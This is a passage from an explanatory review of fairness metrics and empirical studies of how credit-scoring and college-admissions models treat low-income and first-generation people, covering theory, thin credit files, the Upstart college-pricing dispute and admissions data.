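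Jon Kleinberg and colleagues, and separately Alexandra Chouldechova, published general proofs of such conflicts in 2017. A calibrated score cannot also satisfy equalised odds unless base rates are equal or prediction is perfect. When base rates differ, even perfect prediction fails to satisfy demographic parity. A lender that knew exactly who would repay would approve 90% of one group and 75% of the other, and would have to make deliberate mistakes to equalise the rates. Priyadarshini and Gago-Masague cite a proof that the average error across the two groups must then be at least half the difference in base rates, or 7.5% here.

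These theorems are harder to avoid with income than with most other labels. People with less money are, almost by definition, less able to absorb a financial setback, so a lender should expect low-income borrowers to default more often for as long as the category exists. Unequal base rates between racial groups, by contrast, may shrink as the conditions behind them change. For first-generation borrowers with the same pay and savings as other borrowers, the difference in default rates could be small or absent.

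Nielsen, Raaschou-Pedersen and colleagues (2024), in *Trading off performance and human oversight in algorithmic policy*, found the same conflict in real data on class. They trained models to predict who would complete a degree, using data on Danish students who entered higher education between 2006 and 2016, and tested the models on the 2017 entrants. They then compared students above and below the median socioeconomic status. They could not reject sufficiency for any model, but they rejected equal average scores and equalised odds for nearly every model and every trait they tested. The errors generally went against historically disadvantaged groups, except that the models were biased against men. Failing to reject sufficiency does not prove that it holds, and the study covers only students whom universities had admitted.

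They also used ABROCA, a metric that doesn't require choosing a cut-off. An ROC curve plots the share of successful students a ranking would admit against the share of unsuccessful ones, as the cut-off moves from strict to lenient. ABROCA is the area between two groups' curves, and it is zero when the ranking separates future graduates from dropouts equally well in both groups. A model can have an ABROCA of zero and still give one group much lower scores on average.

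### How conditional parity hides an income gap

*Conditional parity* compares only people who are alike in some respect *L* that the auditor accepts as a good reason for different treatment:

P(*A* = 1 | *L* = *l*, *G* = low) = P(*A* = 1 | *L* = *l*, *G* = higher)

*The Fairness Field Guide* (2022) calls such reasons legitimate if ethics or the law can justify them. In lending, income is the usual choice. *Digital Discrimination in Dating Apps and the Dutch Breeze case* (2024) suggests that a mortgage lender could treat ethnic groups differently only to the extent that their incomes differ. *Auditing and Enforcing Conditional Fairness via Optimal Transport* (2024) also uses income level in its loan example.

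Controlling for income is reasonable when the auditor is testing for racial bias. When the groups are themselves income groups, it removes the difference being tested. If "low-income" means earning under $50,000, no income occurs in both the low-income and higher-income groups. The formal definition in *Auditing and Enforcing Conditional Fairness* requires equal treatment only at values of *L* (here, income) that occur in both groups, so every lender passes, including one that rejects all low-income applicants.

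An auditor would probably notice that mistake. It is easier to miss when *L* is something that income strongly affects, such as savings, debts or a credit score. If the auditor compares applicants with the same score from the lender above, the gap of 30 points falls to zero, because the lender approves everyone from both groups at 95% and 80% and nobody at 60% and 50%. Differences in risk explain the gap if the scores are right. But the comparison would not reveal whether the lender has given scores that are too low to people like Carla, who earns little but would very probably repay.

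Coots and colleagues, writing about race and gender, argue that an auditor who adjusts for everything a model takes into account will find that the group label has no effect, as long as the model does not use the label. The same problem limits the *conditional marginal effect*, which is the change in an applicant's chance of refusal that goes with belonging to a group, holding legitimate credit characteristics constant. Kumar and colleagues say the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau has used this measure. If the bureau applied it to income and held enough of those characteristics constant, it would find a small effect no matter how the lender treated poor people.

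Equal opportunity has a milder form of the same problem. *On conditional parity as a notion of non-discrimination in machine learning* (2017) shows that demographic parity, equal opportunity, equalised odds and counterfactual fairness are all special cases of conditional parity, with different choices of *L*, the variables conditioned on. For equal opportunity, *L* is repayment. According to the paper, including a trait in *L* allows a lender to discriminate on it. An auditor who conditions on repayment therefore excuses whatever part of the gap between income groups comes from money's effect on repayment.

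First-generation applicants can be compared with others after conditioning on income, because both groups include people with low and higher incomes. In the Common App data, 54% of first-generation applicants and 11% of others had low incomes. Suppose a college admits 30% of low-income applicants and 50% of the rest, regardless of their parents' schooling. It will admit 39% of first-generation applicants and 48% of others, but this 9-point gap disappears among applicants with similar incomes. Whether the overall gap is fair depends on whether the college had a good reason to favour richer applicants.

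Conditioning can also hurt the group it is meant to protect. Hurlin and colleagues give the example of car insurance, where women have fewer serious accidents than men with the same driving record, so charging both the same price overcharges women. First-generation borrowers who never went to college could be overcharged in a similar way if lack of money kept some of the most able from attending.

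An auditor can at least report the gap before and after adding each factor. If the gap is 30 points at first, 24 after adjusting for recent missed payments, and 3 after also adjusting for savings, a reader can see that most of the argument is about whether to adjust for savings.

### Counterfactual fairness

*Counterfactual fairness* concerns one person at a time. A decision is fair if the same person would have received it had she belonged to the other group:

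P(*A*<sub>low</sub> = 1 | *X* = *x*, *G* = low) = P(*A*<sub>higher</sub> = 1 | *X* = *x*, *G* = low)

*X* is everything in her file, and the subscript gives the group she belongs to in the imagined case.

Testing an admissions model for counterfactual fairness requires changing more than an applicant's answer about her parents' education. Suppose Hana's parents never went to college. If they had degrees, she might have gone to a different school, taken other courses and written about other things, and the college would have to alter all of these before running its model again. If it changed only "no degree" to "degree" on her form, any model that does not use that question would pass.

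To do that, it needs a causal model of how parents' schooling affects everything else. Kumar and colleagues object that such models rest on assumptions that observed data cannot confirm. They also summarise a deeper objection from Issa Kohler-Hausmann and Lily Hu, who argue that some traits a causal model treats as effects of a social category are part of the category itself. This objection is especially strong for class. Being well off consists largely of having savings, a safe neighbourhood and a well-equipped school, so it is unclear which of her present traits a better-off Hana would keep.

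Counterfactual fairness can also lead to worse outcomes. *Measuring, Interpreting, and Improving Fairness of Algorithms using Causal Inference* (2023) discusses a simple model of a college that wants more graduates and more minority students. It reports that, in this model, the college could always improve on a policy that satisfies counterfactual fairness, or any of four other causal metrics, by doing better on one aim without doing worse on the other. That result concerns race. Yu and colleagues suggested that future research test counterfactual fairness for their groups.

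### Measuring income without a cut-off

The metrics so far need two groups, and therefore an income cut-off. Two metrics for continuous traits do without one.

*Generalised demographic parity* takes the approval rate at each level of income, *m*(*s*), and measures how far it is from the overall rate, *m̄*, on average:

average of |*m*(*s*) − *m̄*| over all applicants

The lender in the earlier example approves 40% of the poorest fifth and 80% of each of the other fifths, for an overall rate of 72%. The poorest fifth is 32 points below that rate and everyone else is 8 points above it, so the weighted average gap is 0.2 × 32 + 0.8 × 8 = 12.8 points. The two-group comparison gave a gap of 40 or 10 points, depending on the cut-off.

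*Maximal correlation*, also known as the Hirschfeld–Gebelein–Rényi coefficient, is the highest correlation anyone could obtain between decisions and income after transforming each in any way they liked:

max over *f* and *g* of corr(*f*(*A*), *g*(income))

The maximal correlation is zero only if decisions and income are independent, and it can detect patterns that an ordinary correlation misses. For example, a college that recruits poor students and also favours rich ones might have admission rates of 30%, 20%, 10%, 20% and 30% from the poorest fifth to the richest. The ordinary correlation between admission and income rank is then zero, but the maximal correlation is 0.18 and generalised demographic parity gives 6.4 percentage points.

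Neither metric shows which income group is disadvantaged. A lender that favoured poor applicants could get the same result as one that favoured rich applicants, so an auditor also needs to plot approval against income. Both metrics need enough applicants at every income level, and in a small sample a flexible search for the highest correlation will tend to find a correlation by chance. Like demographic parity, both metrics ignore repayment, although an auditor who knew which applicants would repay could calculate the metrics for those applicants alone.

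### Applicants who are both low-income and first-generation

Testing income and parents' schooling separately can give a misleading picture. Suppose 1,000 people apply to a college:

| | Applicants | Admitted |
|---|---|---|
| Low-income and first-generation | 200 | 60 (30%) |
| Low-income only | 100 | 50 (50%) |
| First-generation only | 100 | 50 (50%) |
| Neither | 600 | 300 (50%) |

The college admits 37% of low-income applicants and 50% of others. It also admits 37% of first-generation applicants and 50% of others. It admits applicants with only one of these disadvantages at the same rate as those with neither, but its rate for those with both is 20 points lower. If the college tested only for income and parents' schooling separately, it might conclude that it has two moderate problems of 13 points each.

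The remedy is to apply each metric to all four combinations. This gets harder with more labels, because each one doubles the number of groups, so five labels make thirty-two groups with fewer applicants in each. The margin of error on a 30% admission rate is about 6 points either way for a group of 200 applicants, but about 20 points for a group of 20, which is as large as the gap in the example. *Digital Discrimination in Dating Apps* raises the same difficulty about conditioning on several traits at once.

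Roy and Papadopoulos built a metric for overlapping groups of sex and wealth, called Socio-Economic Parity. In its simplest form, it requires the favourable rate for less wealthy women, and for less wealthy men, to equal the rate for the whole population:

P(*A* = 1 | wealth below the cut-off, sex = *s*) = P(*A* = 1), for each sex *s*

The full version also rewards effort among the less wealthy, which raises the question of what counts as effort.

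### Roemer's circumstances and effort

The economist John Roemer divides the causes of a person's success into *circumstances*, such as being born poor, for which she should not be held responsible, and *effort*, his term for everything for which she can fairly be held responsible. He thinks each society should decide democratically which causes belong in each category.

Heidari, Gummadi and colleagues (2018), in *A Moral Framework for Understanding of Fair ML through Economic Models*, set out two versions of equal opportunity that use this division. Let *c* be circumstances, *e* effort and *F* the distribution of benefits that a policy produces. The first version, based on the philosopher John Rawls, requires people who make the same effort to have the same prospects, whatever their circumstances:

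*F*( · | *c*, *e*) = *F*( · | *c*′, *e*)

Roemer objects that circumstances also affect how much effort people make. He therefore replaces *e* with a person's rank, *π*, among people in the same circumstances:

*F*( · | *c*, *π*) = *F*( · | *c*′, *π*)

Under this version, called luck egalitarian, someone in the top tenth of a poor group should have the same prospects as someone in the top tenth of a rich one.

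Heidari and colleagues then show that common fairness metrics are special cases of these two definitions. They define a person's advantage as what she actually gets minus what she should get on the basis of effort alone. Each metric contains a different assumption about the second part:

| Metric | What determines what a person should get | Version |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | Nothing: everyone should get the same | Rawlsian |
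| Equalised odds | The actual outcome, such as repayment | Rawlsian |
| Equal repayment rates at each decision | The model's prediction | Luck egalitarian |

Under equalised odds, applicants count as deserving a loan only if they would repay it. The lender with 1,000 applicants refuses 30 higher-income applicants who would repay and lends to 30 who would default. Among low-income applicants, it refuses 90 who would repay and lends to 30 who would default.

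In the third row, people count as responsible for their risk even if it never leads to harm. Heidari and colleagues compare this to drink-driving laws, which punish drunk drivers whether or not they crash. The comparison is persuasive when people choose the risk, but much less so for a borrower whose risk is high because she has no savings and her parents have none to lend her.

On this account, the impossibility theorems describe a clash between moral assumptions as well as between numbers. Heidari and colleagues argue that usually at most one of the assumptions is acceptable in a given setting, so there is often no need to satisfy both metrics. This helps a regulator who knows what borrowers are responsible for, but people disagree about that when it comes to class. None of the three assumptions seems right for a default caused partly by bad luck and partly by bad choices.

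The researchers also propose a metric that selects the model with the highest average benefit for the worst-off group, subject to a limit on errors. It does not aim for equality, so a lender could not improve its score by rejecting 180 more higher-income applicants. In a test on crime predictions for 1,994 American communities, a method that equalised errors between groups left the disadvantaged communities much worse off than this one did. The test only illustrates the idea, because the researchers made up the figures for how much each community benefits.

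### Grades from unequal schools

Elena and Farid are a good test of Roemer's idea. Suppose both have a grade average of 3.7. That puts Elena ahead of 95% of the students at her school, which offers two advanced courses, and Farid ahead of 70% at his, which offers twenty.

If grades measure effort directly, the Rawlsian version gives Elena and Farid equal chances. Roemer's version treats the school as a circumstance, so it compares students by their rank within their own school. Elena is ahead of 95% of her school, so she should have the same chance as a student ahead of 95% of Farid's school, who might have a 3.9 average. She should also have a better chance than Farid.

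Grades are open to objection as a measure of effort because effort depends on circumstances. A student may work less hard because nobody at home has been to college and nobody at school has told her that calculus matters. Roemer's ranking accounts for such disadvantages to the extent that everyone at her school shares them, because it compares her only with other students there.

The metric does not account for differences between students at the same school. Elena's classmate Marco works twenty hours a week and looks after two younger brothers. His average is 3.2, so he ranks below her, and the metric treats the difference as one of effort. The college could limit the comparison to students who also have jobs and care for relatives, but each further circumstance shrinks the group. Eventually Marco is the only person in it, and his rank cannot show how hard he tried.

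Ranking can also remove differences that some people consider earned. If Farid's school selects its pupils by exam, his rank is lower partly because his classmates are unusually able. Rawls counted talent as a legitimate source of inequality, but other philosophers disagree. A college also has a practical concern, because Elena may deserve a place as much as anyone but lack the mathematics that a first-year engineering course assumes.

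Roy and Papadopoulos faced the same problem when they used working hours as an example of effort. They counted people as making a high effort if they worked more than the average for their own sex, which is a partial step towards Roemer's ranking. Among less wealthy women who met that standard, a model trained for conditional parity predicted a high income for 35%, while a model trained on the stricter version of their metric, which applies within each occupation, did so for 56%. The second model also predicted a high income for 47% of the women in this group who did not have one. A woman who works thirty paid hours because she is also caring for a child gets no extra credit for effort. The researchers say that others could use a different measure of effort, but any such measure would need to separate how hard she works from how much time she has for paid work.

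## What lending models do to low-income borrowers

Blattner and Nelson (2021), in *How Costly is Noise?*, estimated that American lenders approved about 35% of low-income mortgage applicants and more than 50% of other applicants. A gap like this can have several causes. Low-income people may miss payments more often. Their credit records may contain less information, so a model predicts less accurately who will repay. Or the model may use an input, such as the applicant's college, that counts against people because of their background.

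A remedy for one cause may do nothing about another. For example, removing an applicant's college from a model's inputs will not help if the problem is a short credit record.

### Real differences in repayment

Some of the gap reflects real risk. In *Credit Scores*, Albanesi and Vamossy (2024) studied the credit records of about a million American households. Of the people in the bottom fifth by income, 36% had a delinquent account, compared with 13% of everyone else. Blattner and Nelson also estimated that low-income mortgage applicants were riskier on average.

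These figures do not show that low-income people are less careful with money. Blattner and Nelson cite research finding that recessions hit low-income workers' earnings harder and that a shortage of ready cash is an important cause of default.

Both pairs of researchers used credit bureaus' estimates of income, so some people are probably in the wrong income group. The method behind Blattner and Nelson's figures is proprietary, which makes it hard to tell whether its errors are related to people's credit records.

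### Why thin credit files lead to wrong refusals

A credit file is a credit bureau's record of someone's loans and payments. Lenders call it thin if it covers only a few accounts or a short period. A thin file makes it harder to predict whether someone will repay, so lenders may reject people who would have repaid.

Suppose two groups of 1,000 applicants are equally risky. Each has 500 safe borrowers with a 96% chance of repaying and 500 risky borrowers with an 80% chance. The lender approves anyone whose estimated chance of repaying is at least 90%. The credit score sorts 90% of applicants correctly in the group with thick credit files, but only 60% in the group with thin ones.

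| | Thick files | Thin files |
|---|---|---|
| Safe borrowers marked as safe | 450 | 300 |
| Risky borrowers marked as safe | 50 | 200 |
| Average chance of repaying among those marked as safe | 94.4% | 89.6% |
| Decision on those marked as safe | Approve | Reject |

The lender approves 450 of the 500 safe borrowers with thick credit files and none of the safe borrowers with thin ones. It applies the same standard to both groups, and its estimates are right on average.

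Poor information can also help a group. If the lender required only an 85% chance of repayment, it would approve everyone with a thin file, because even those scored as risky would have an average chance of 86.4%. It would still reject people with thick files who were scored as risky, because their average chance is 81.6%. Thin files therefore harm a group most when its average risk is already too high for the lender.

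To find out how large the problem is, Blattner and Nelson linked credit records for 50 million people to property and marketing data. They tested VantageScore 3.0, a widely used credit score, on people who applied for mortgages between 2009 and 2016. They could not know whether rejected applicants would have repaid a mortgage, so they checked whether applicants fell at least 90 days behind on other debts, such as credit cards and car loans, within two years.

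The score's accuracy, measured by AUC, was 9% lower for applicants in the bottom quarter by income than for the rest. The researchers then trained their own models on about 365,000 applicants. Some of these were machine-learning models that used 219 pieces of information from each credit file. The accuracy gap stayed virtually the same when the researchers trained a separate model for low-income people or gave the two income groups equal weight in training.

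Differences in what credit files contained, such as the number of accounts and any past defaults, accounted for about half of the accuracy gap. VantageScore's AUC was 0.72 for people with one or two accounts and 0.85 for people with ten to fourteen.

Most of the remaining gap was among people with no recorded default. Blattner and Nelson checked whether missing payday loan records explained it, but adding those records did not narrow the gap. They found some evidence that a first default is harder to predict for low-income people, perhaps because their incomes vary more. A longer credit file would help only a little with this, since it can't show that a borrower's employer is about to close.

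### What more accurate scores would change

Blattner and Nelson also estimated how many more people lenders would approve if credit scores were equally accurate for everyone. They first needed to know how often borrowers near the lenders' cut-off defaulted. US regulators regularly examine banks under the Community Reinvestment Act, a 1977 law that encourages them to lend throughout their local communities. Banks approve more loans shortly before an exam, and the extra borrowers are people they would otherwise have narrowly turned down. If a bank made ten extra loans and saw three extra defaults, the default rate near its cut-off would be 30%.

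The researchers compared the default rate of borrowers near the cut-off with the average rate. If borrowers near the cut-off default much more often, lenders must have good information about risk. If the two rates are almost the same, lenders can barely use their information to tell good risks from bad.

According to the resulting simulation, equally accurate scores would raise approval rates for minority applicants by 8 percentage points, closing about half of their gap with other applicants. For low-income applicants, the increase would be only 0.8 points, leaving most of the income gap in place. More accurate scores would help lenders find low-income people who would repay, but also turn down more of those who would default.

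The estimate for low-income applicants is also the less reliable one, because the link between the exams and lending to this group was statistically weaker. A small change in the approval rate can hide a larger change in who gets approved. If a careful borrower gets a loan in place of someone who would have defaulted, the approval rate stays the same, but the careful borrower is much better off.

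Wrong refusals may also have lasting effects. Someone who cannot get a loan cannot build a record of repaying one, so the next lender sees the same thin credit file. Information other than credit scores can partly make up for a thin file. When Blattner and Nelson simulated lenders that used only credit scores, the gap in wrong refusals between disadvantaged applicants and others grew.

### Whether better models can make up for thin files

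Albanesi and Vamossy are more hopeful about better models. They built a machine-learning model from the kind of credit-report information that ordinary scores use, and compared it with a widely used credit score. The aim of both was to predict whether someone would fall at least 90 days behind on any debt within two years. These were the AUCs for predictions made between 2006 and 2016:

| | Credit score | Machine-learning model |
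|---|---|---|
| Bottom fifth by income | 0.735 | 0.855 |
| Everyone else | 0.867 | 0.908 |
| Difference | 0.132 | 0.053 |

The new model was more accurate for both groups, and the gap between them shrank by more than half. Thin files are a likely reason the bottom fifth gained more. By the researchers' definition, 93% of people in that group had thin files, compared with 39% of everyone else, and the new model performed much better on such files than the credit score did. The new model also gave more weight to how much people owed and less to the length of their credit history, which would probably help someone who has had one credit card for two years and keeps the balance low.

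A more accurate model could still give low-income people worse scores, so Albanesi and Vamossy compared how the two methods ranked everyone. Low-income people who did not later default rose by about 6 percentiles under the new model, equivalent to roughly 33 points on a credit score. Those who did default fell by less than one percentile, according to the study's regression estimates.

Albanesi and Vamossy present their results as contradicting Blattner and Nelson's, but the two studies tested different people. Blattner and Nelson studied mortgage applicants, while Albanesi and Vamossy drew their sample from everyone with a credit file. That sample included people already in default, whose defaults are comparatively easy to predict because 85% of them were still in default a quarter later.

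The results were also less encouraging for the people Albanesi and Vamossy could match to mortgage records. Their model ranked these people lower than the credit score did, by about 3 percentiles for those with low incomes and nearly 6 for the rest. Low-income people rose relative to the others, but a lender with a fixed cut-off might still approve fewer of them.

The studies also disagree about how much existing scores can be improved. Blattner and Nelson's models were about as accurate as VantageScore, while Albanesi and Vamossy's model was clearly better than the score they tested. Neither study has data from after 2017, and newer commercial scores may have caught up. A better model can probably help many low-income people with thin files, but both studies' models were still less accurate for them than for everyone else.

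### Separate cut-offs for poorer neighbourhoods

A lender can also keep its score and change the cut-off. Meursault, Moulton and colleagues (2022) tested this at the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia in *One Threshold Doesn’t Fit All*, comparing low- and moderate-income (LMI) neighbourhoods, which bank regulators define by median income, with all others.

The researchers trained models on credit records from 2000 to 2021, excluding people already at least 90 days behind on a debt. They then simulated a lender that gains one unit on each repaid loan and loses four on each default. With the single cut-off that earned the most, the lender approved 85% of creditworthy people in low- and moderate-income (LMI) neighbourhoods and 91% in other neighbourhoods, a 6-point gap on the fairness metric called equal opportunity.

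Meursault and colleagues lowered the approval cut-off for low- and moderate-income (LMI) neighbourhoods until the lender approved about 91% of creditworthy people in both LMI and other neighbourhoods. They left the cut-off for other neighbourhoods unchanged, so nobody in those areas lost a loan. Closing the gap reduced simulated profit by about 0.6%.

The lower cut-off also let in more people who would default. For every 1,000 people in LMI neighbourhoods, the study's figures work out as follows:

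| | Single cut-off | Separate cut-offs |
|---|---|---|
| Approved and would repay | 586 | 682 |
| Approved and would default | 23 | 41 |

The lower cut-off gives 96 more people a loan they can repay and 18 more people a loan they cannot, or about five to one. Whether the lender gains depends on how much a default costs. Meursault and colleagues say that a lender may need as many as six good accounts to make up for one default on ordinary credit cards, and about three on cards for riskier borrowers. At their own figure of four good accounts per default, the change in the table would raise profit. That is hard to reconcile with the 0.6% loss they report, so the cost to lenders is uncertain. The profit figure also leaves out the harm to the 18 borrowers, who may face debt collectors and have more trouble borrowing again.

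Meursault and colleagues suggest that lenders introduce separate cut-offs when they adopt a better model. In their simulation, a lender that moved from a traditional statistical model to machine learning and adopted separate cut-offs closed a 7-point gap and still raised its profit by about half a percent. But it would have earned slightly more with the new model and a single cut-off, so a lender that cares only about profit would still have a reason to avoid separate ones.

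Neighbourhood is also only a rough guide to a person's income. The credit records did not include incomes, so the researchers could not test a cut-off based on income itself. They leave open whether US law would allow cut-offs that vary by neighbourhood.

### Upstart and the price of a college

Lenders were basing loan prices on borrowers' colleges well before machine learning became common. The Student Borrower Protection Center's *Educational Redlining* (2020) describes a 2007 investigation in which New York's attorney general found that interest rates at one large lender differed by up to 6% depending on the borrower's school. The Center, an advocacy group, wanted to know whether newer lenders did the same.

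It asked Upstart for loan offers for an invented 24-year-old in New York. He worked as a financial analyst, earned $50,000, had $5,000 in savings and wanted to refinance $30,000 of student loans. The Center changed only his college. These were the offers for a five-year loan:

| College | Annual rate | Fee | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York University | 16.34% | $1,231 | $42,288 |
| New Mexico State University | 19.23% | $1,862 | $44,011 |
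| Howard University | 21.29% | $1,960 | $45,785 |

The man would pay about $3,500 more if he had gone to Howard, a historically Black university, than if he had gone to New York University. That is about $58 a month, which could itself make him more likely to miss a payment. On a three-year loan, the difference was about $580.

The Center was mainly concerned with race, but its test is also relevant to class because it held the borrower's income and savings constant. The offers suggest that Upstart's model did what Ana's lender wanted to do and charged people with the same pay different prices because of where they had studied. Welbeck and Kaufman (2020), writing for the Center, quote a letter in which Upstart said its main educational input was the average test score of each college's incoming students. A student with excellent scores who chose a cheaper college near home would be assigned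 her classmates' average score. Test scores also tend to rise with family income.

The test used one invented borrower, and the Center published detailed offers for only three colleges, although KPBS (2020) reported that the group applied for dozens of loans. Latin Post (2020) reported an objection that the applications used different credit reports, which could explain part of the difference in price. However, a review by the Office of Senator Warren and other senators said that Upstart did not dispute that a Howard graduate would pay more. The test also cannot show whether Howard graduates with this man's pay and savings default more often than NYU graduates.

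Upstart rejected the Center's conclusion. Paul Gu, one of Upstart's founders, wrote in *Upstart's Commitment to Fair Lending* that the company tested its model every quarter on millions of real applicants. He said the tests consistently showed that data on education, occupation and employment reduced bias. Upstart (2021) later told US regulators that its model gave borrowers in every demographic group lower interest rates than traditional underwriting would.

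Both sides could be right, because they made different comparisons. Suppose a traditional lender would charge both graduates 25% because neither has much credit history. Upstart's offers of about 21% to the Howard graduate and 16% to the NYU graduate would then be better for both, but the Howard graduate would still pay more because of his college.

Upstart's evidence also does not isolate the effect of education data. The Chicago Fed's *Recent Fair Lending Developments* explains that the company compared its model with a hypothetical one that used traditional credit information and no machine learning. If Upstart's model approves more low-income people, the reason could be the college data, the machine learning or another new input. The Center made a similar objection. A better test would be to run Upstart's model on the same applicants with and without their college data, and compare prices,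 approvals and accuracy by income.

In July 2020 the Center and the NAACP Legal Defense Fund, a civil rights organisation, sent Upstart a letter alleging that its model probably broke fair-lending law. The three later agreed to have a law firm, Relman Colfax, monitor the model. Its findings gave each side something:

- In 2021 the firm reported on whether the model's inputs acted as proxies for race and national origin. The NAACP Legal Defense Fund (2021) noted that such tests could not completely rule out proxies formed by several inputs together.
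- In 2022 Relman Colfax identified what would probably have been a workable and less discriminatory version of the model. Upstart had already updated its model by then, so the firm recommended running the same search on the new one.
- In 2024 the firm ended its work with *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network’s Lending Model* (Relman Colfax, 2024). It had found no evidence of close proxies for protected groups and no disparities in pricing, but it did find lower approval rates for Black applicants, according to the Student Borrower Protection Center's *LDF, SBPC, and Upstart Announce Final Monitorship Report* (2024).

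The monitoring ended in an impasse, although Upstart had adopted nearly all of the firm's recommendations. National Mortgage News' *Upstart says it's improving AI models after report finds race approval disparities* reported that Upstart called approval disparities an industry-wide problem caused by decades of racial inequality.

The finding on prices does not refute the Center's original result. Relman Colfax examined later versions of the model and looked for differences between groups of applicants, while the Center compared offers to the same man with different colleges listed. Attending a particular college can raise a borrower's price even if average prices do not differ by race. The monitor also looked for proxies for protected groups, which do not include low-income or first-generation borrowers, so an input could pass its test and still be a close proxy for class.

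The Center also compared two Wells Fargo student loans. This comparison is more directly about class, because community colleges enrol many low-income and first-generation students. A computer science student borrowing $10,000 would pay 10.87% interest at a community college and 8.22% at a four-year university, which would make the community college loan $1,134 more expensive in total. These rates are averages of the ranges the bank quoted, so a student might get a different rate. At the top of the two ranges, the university loan cost $135 more in total, because the borrower had 15 years to repay it instead of 12.

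### Bank records and family circumstances

Some lenders now look at cash-flow data, the record of money going into and out of a bank account. This could help people with little credit history, such as tenants who have never borrowed but always pay their rent. But their bank statements may show a balance close to zero before every payday, and a model could count that against them even if they have never missed a bill. Fannie Mae's software avoids this problem by using bank data only in the applicant's favor.

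In *Fair Models in Credit*, Kim, Lessmann and colleagues (2023) studied a lender that used cash-flow data much more extensively. They had bank transactions, credit bureau data and details of the phones or computers of 129,457 people in Spain who took out loans of up to €700 between 2013 and 2019. They trained a model to predict repayment without giving it data on the borrowers' sex, age, marital status, single parenthood or number of children, and then compared its decisions across those groups.

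They used a form of equalised odds that combines the gap in approvals among people who repaid with the gap among people who defaulted. They treated any result within 10 percentage points of zero as fair. By that standard, the model was fair on each trait separately, but not on some combinations of traits:

| Group | Compared with | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|
| Single parents | Everyone else | −2.6 |
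| Single parents under 25 | Other people under 25 | −12.1 |
| People with one or two children | People with none | −0.4 |
| People under 25 with one or two children | People under 25 with none | −14.0 |

A lender that checked only for single parenthood would have missed the problem among young single parents.

Part of the gap probably reflects real differences in repayment. About 65% of all borrowers repaid, but only 52% of young single parents did. The study cannot show how much of the gap comes from lower repayment rates and how much from less accurate predictions.

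The results also don't show that bank data caused the imbalance. The researchers trained versions of the model with less data, but tested these only on single traits. Adding bank records to traditional credit data narrowed the gap in approval rates between married and divorced people from 12.1 points to 8.1. For single parents, it widened the gap slightly, from 3.0 points to 3.7. Adding more types of data also made the predictions more accurate overall.

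Young single parents are more likely than most people to be short of money, but the study had no label for low income, so it does not measure how the model treated low-income people as a group. It also covers only people who had already received a loan.

### Language models as underwriters

A large language model could read an applicant's bank statements and recommend a decision without a separate scoring formula, but lenders have been slow to use models this way.

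A conventional credit model is trained on repayment records, whereas a general-purpose language model is trained mainly on text, which may include stereotypes about poor people. The language model's assessment of an applicant need not match any measured default rate. If it recommended refusing people who receive housing benefits, a lender could not assume that this reflected real risk.

The Center's method would work well here. A lender could give the model versions of the same loan file that differ only in the applicant's college or source of income, and count how often the recommendation changed. The lender would need to run each version several times, because a language model can give different answers to the same file. If the recommendations differed between versions, the lender would know that the model was using the changed detail, but would still need repayment records to find out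 whether that detail predicted default. Nghiem and colleagues used artificial applicants in a similar way to test language models on college admissions.

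## What admissions models do to first-generation and low-income applicants

A model trained on a college's past decisions will learn any advantage that admissions officers gave to rich applicants, so its effect on poorer applicants depends first on how those officers treated them.

### How elite colleges treated rich applicants

*Diversifying Society's Leaders?* (Chetty, Deming and Friedman, 2023) linked parents' tax records to test scores and to several colleges' admissions files. It focused on students who entered college between 2010 and 2015, and on twelve private "Ivy-Plus" colleges: the eight Ivy League universities, Chicago, Duke, MIT and Stanford. Among applicants with the same SAT or ACT scores, those from the richest 1% of families (incomes above $611,000) were 58% more likely to get in than those from middle-class families ($91,000 to $114,000).

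The average Ivy-Plus class of 1,650 included 261 students from the richest 1%. If these students had attended at the same rate as middle-class students with the same scores, there would have been 93. The researchers traced the 168 extra students to five sources:

| Source | Extra students |
|---|---|
| Preference for children of alumni ("legacies") | 52 |
| Stronger non-academic credentials | 35 |
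| Athletic recruitment | 27 |
| Higher application rates | 34 |
| Higher enrolment rates once admitted | 20 |

Chetty and colleagues tested whether legacies were simply better applicants by looking at how they did when they applied elsewhere. Legacies got into the college a parent had attended at four times the rate of other applicants with comparable scores, but did only slightly better than everyone else at other Ivy-Plus colleges.

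Admissions officers gave the richest applicants higher ratings for things like activities and leadership than they gave others with the same test scores, but not higher academic ratings. Much of the difference in nonacademic ratings was associated with attending a private high school. Alvero and colleagues write that elite colleges began asking for essays and extracurricular records in the early twentieth century, when more Jewish students were getting in on high test scores than the colleges wanted.

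Legacies, athletes and applicants with strong non-academic ratings did no better, and sometimes worse, than comparable applicants at reaching very high incomes, elite graduate schools or prestigious employers, so their later outcomes don't support favoring them in admissions. Test scores and academic ratings, by contrast, predicted these outcomes well. Chetty, Deming and Friedman (2026) reached the same conclusions in the published journal article.

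A model trained on these decisions would probably favor applicants with alumni parents, private schooling and long lists of activities. A model trained on a selective public university's decisions might not, because the public universities in the study admitted rich and poor applicants with the same scores at nearly the same rate.

An auditor could also miss the problem by comparing the wrong groups. At a given test score, students from the poorest 40% of families were slightly more likely to attend an Ivy-Plus college than middle-class students. An audit that compared only those two groups would find no disadvantage for the poor and overlook the large advantage of the richest students. Comparing students with equal scores also favors the rich, whose families can pay for test preparation.

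### Replacing test scores with a learned model

One selective American college used to sort applications into top, middle and bottom pools by SAT or ACT score. Staff read every application, starting with the top pool. In *Evaluating a Learned Admission-Prediction Model as a Replacement for Standardized Tests*, Lee, Kizilcec and Joachims (2023) built a model to do this sorting without the scores, which many colleges had stopped requiring during the pandemic. They trained the model on about 80% of 13,248 applications from 2019–20 and tested it on the rest.

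The college had admitted 309 of the 2,650 applicants in the test group. Sorting by test scores put 82.5% of them in a top pool of 1,509. The model's top pool of the same size included 91.9%, or about 29 more admitted applicants.

The researchers then removed what they called sensitive attributes, including race, sex, family income, parents' education and first-generation status, but kept legacy status. The model's top pool now contained only 87.1% of the admitted applicants. The share of the pool from underrepresented minorities fell from 22.9% to 14.6%, while the share of legacies stayed at 5.0%. A college that deletes information about disadvantage but keeps information about alumni parents may therefore make its model less favourable to disadvantaged applicants without reducing the advantages of privileged ones.

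It is uncertain how far the findings of Lee and colleagues apply to class, because they removed all the sensitive attributes together and did not report results for low-income or first-generation applicants. *Ending Affirmative Action Harms Diversity Without Improving Academic Merit*, by Lee, Harvey and colleagues, looked at race specifically and concluded that removing it from a ranking model reduced diversity without producing an academically stronger group.

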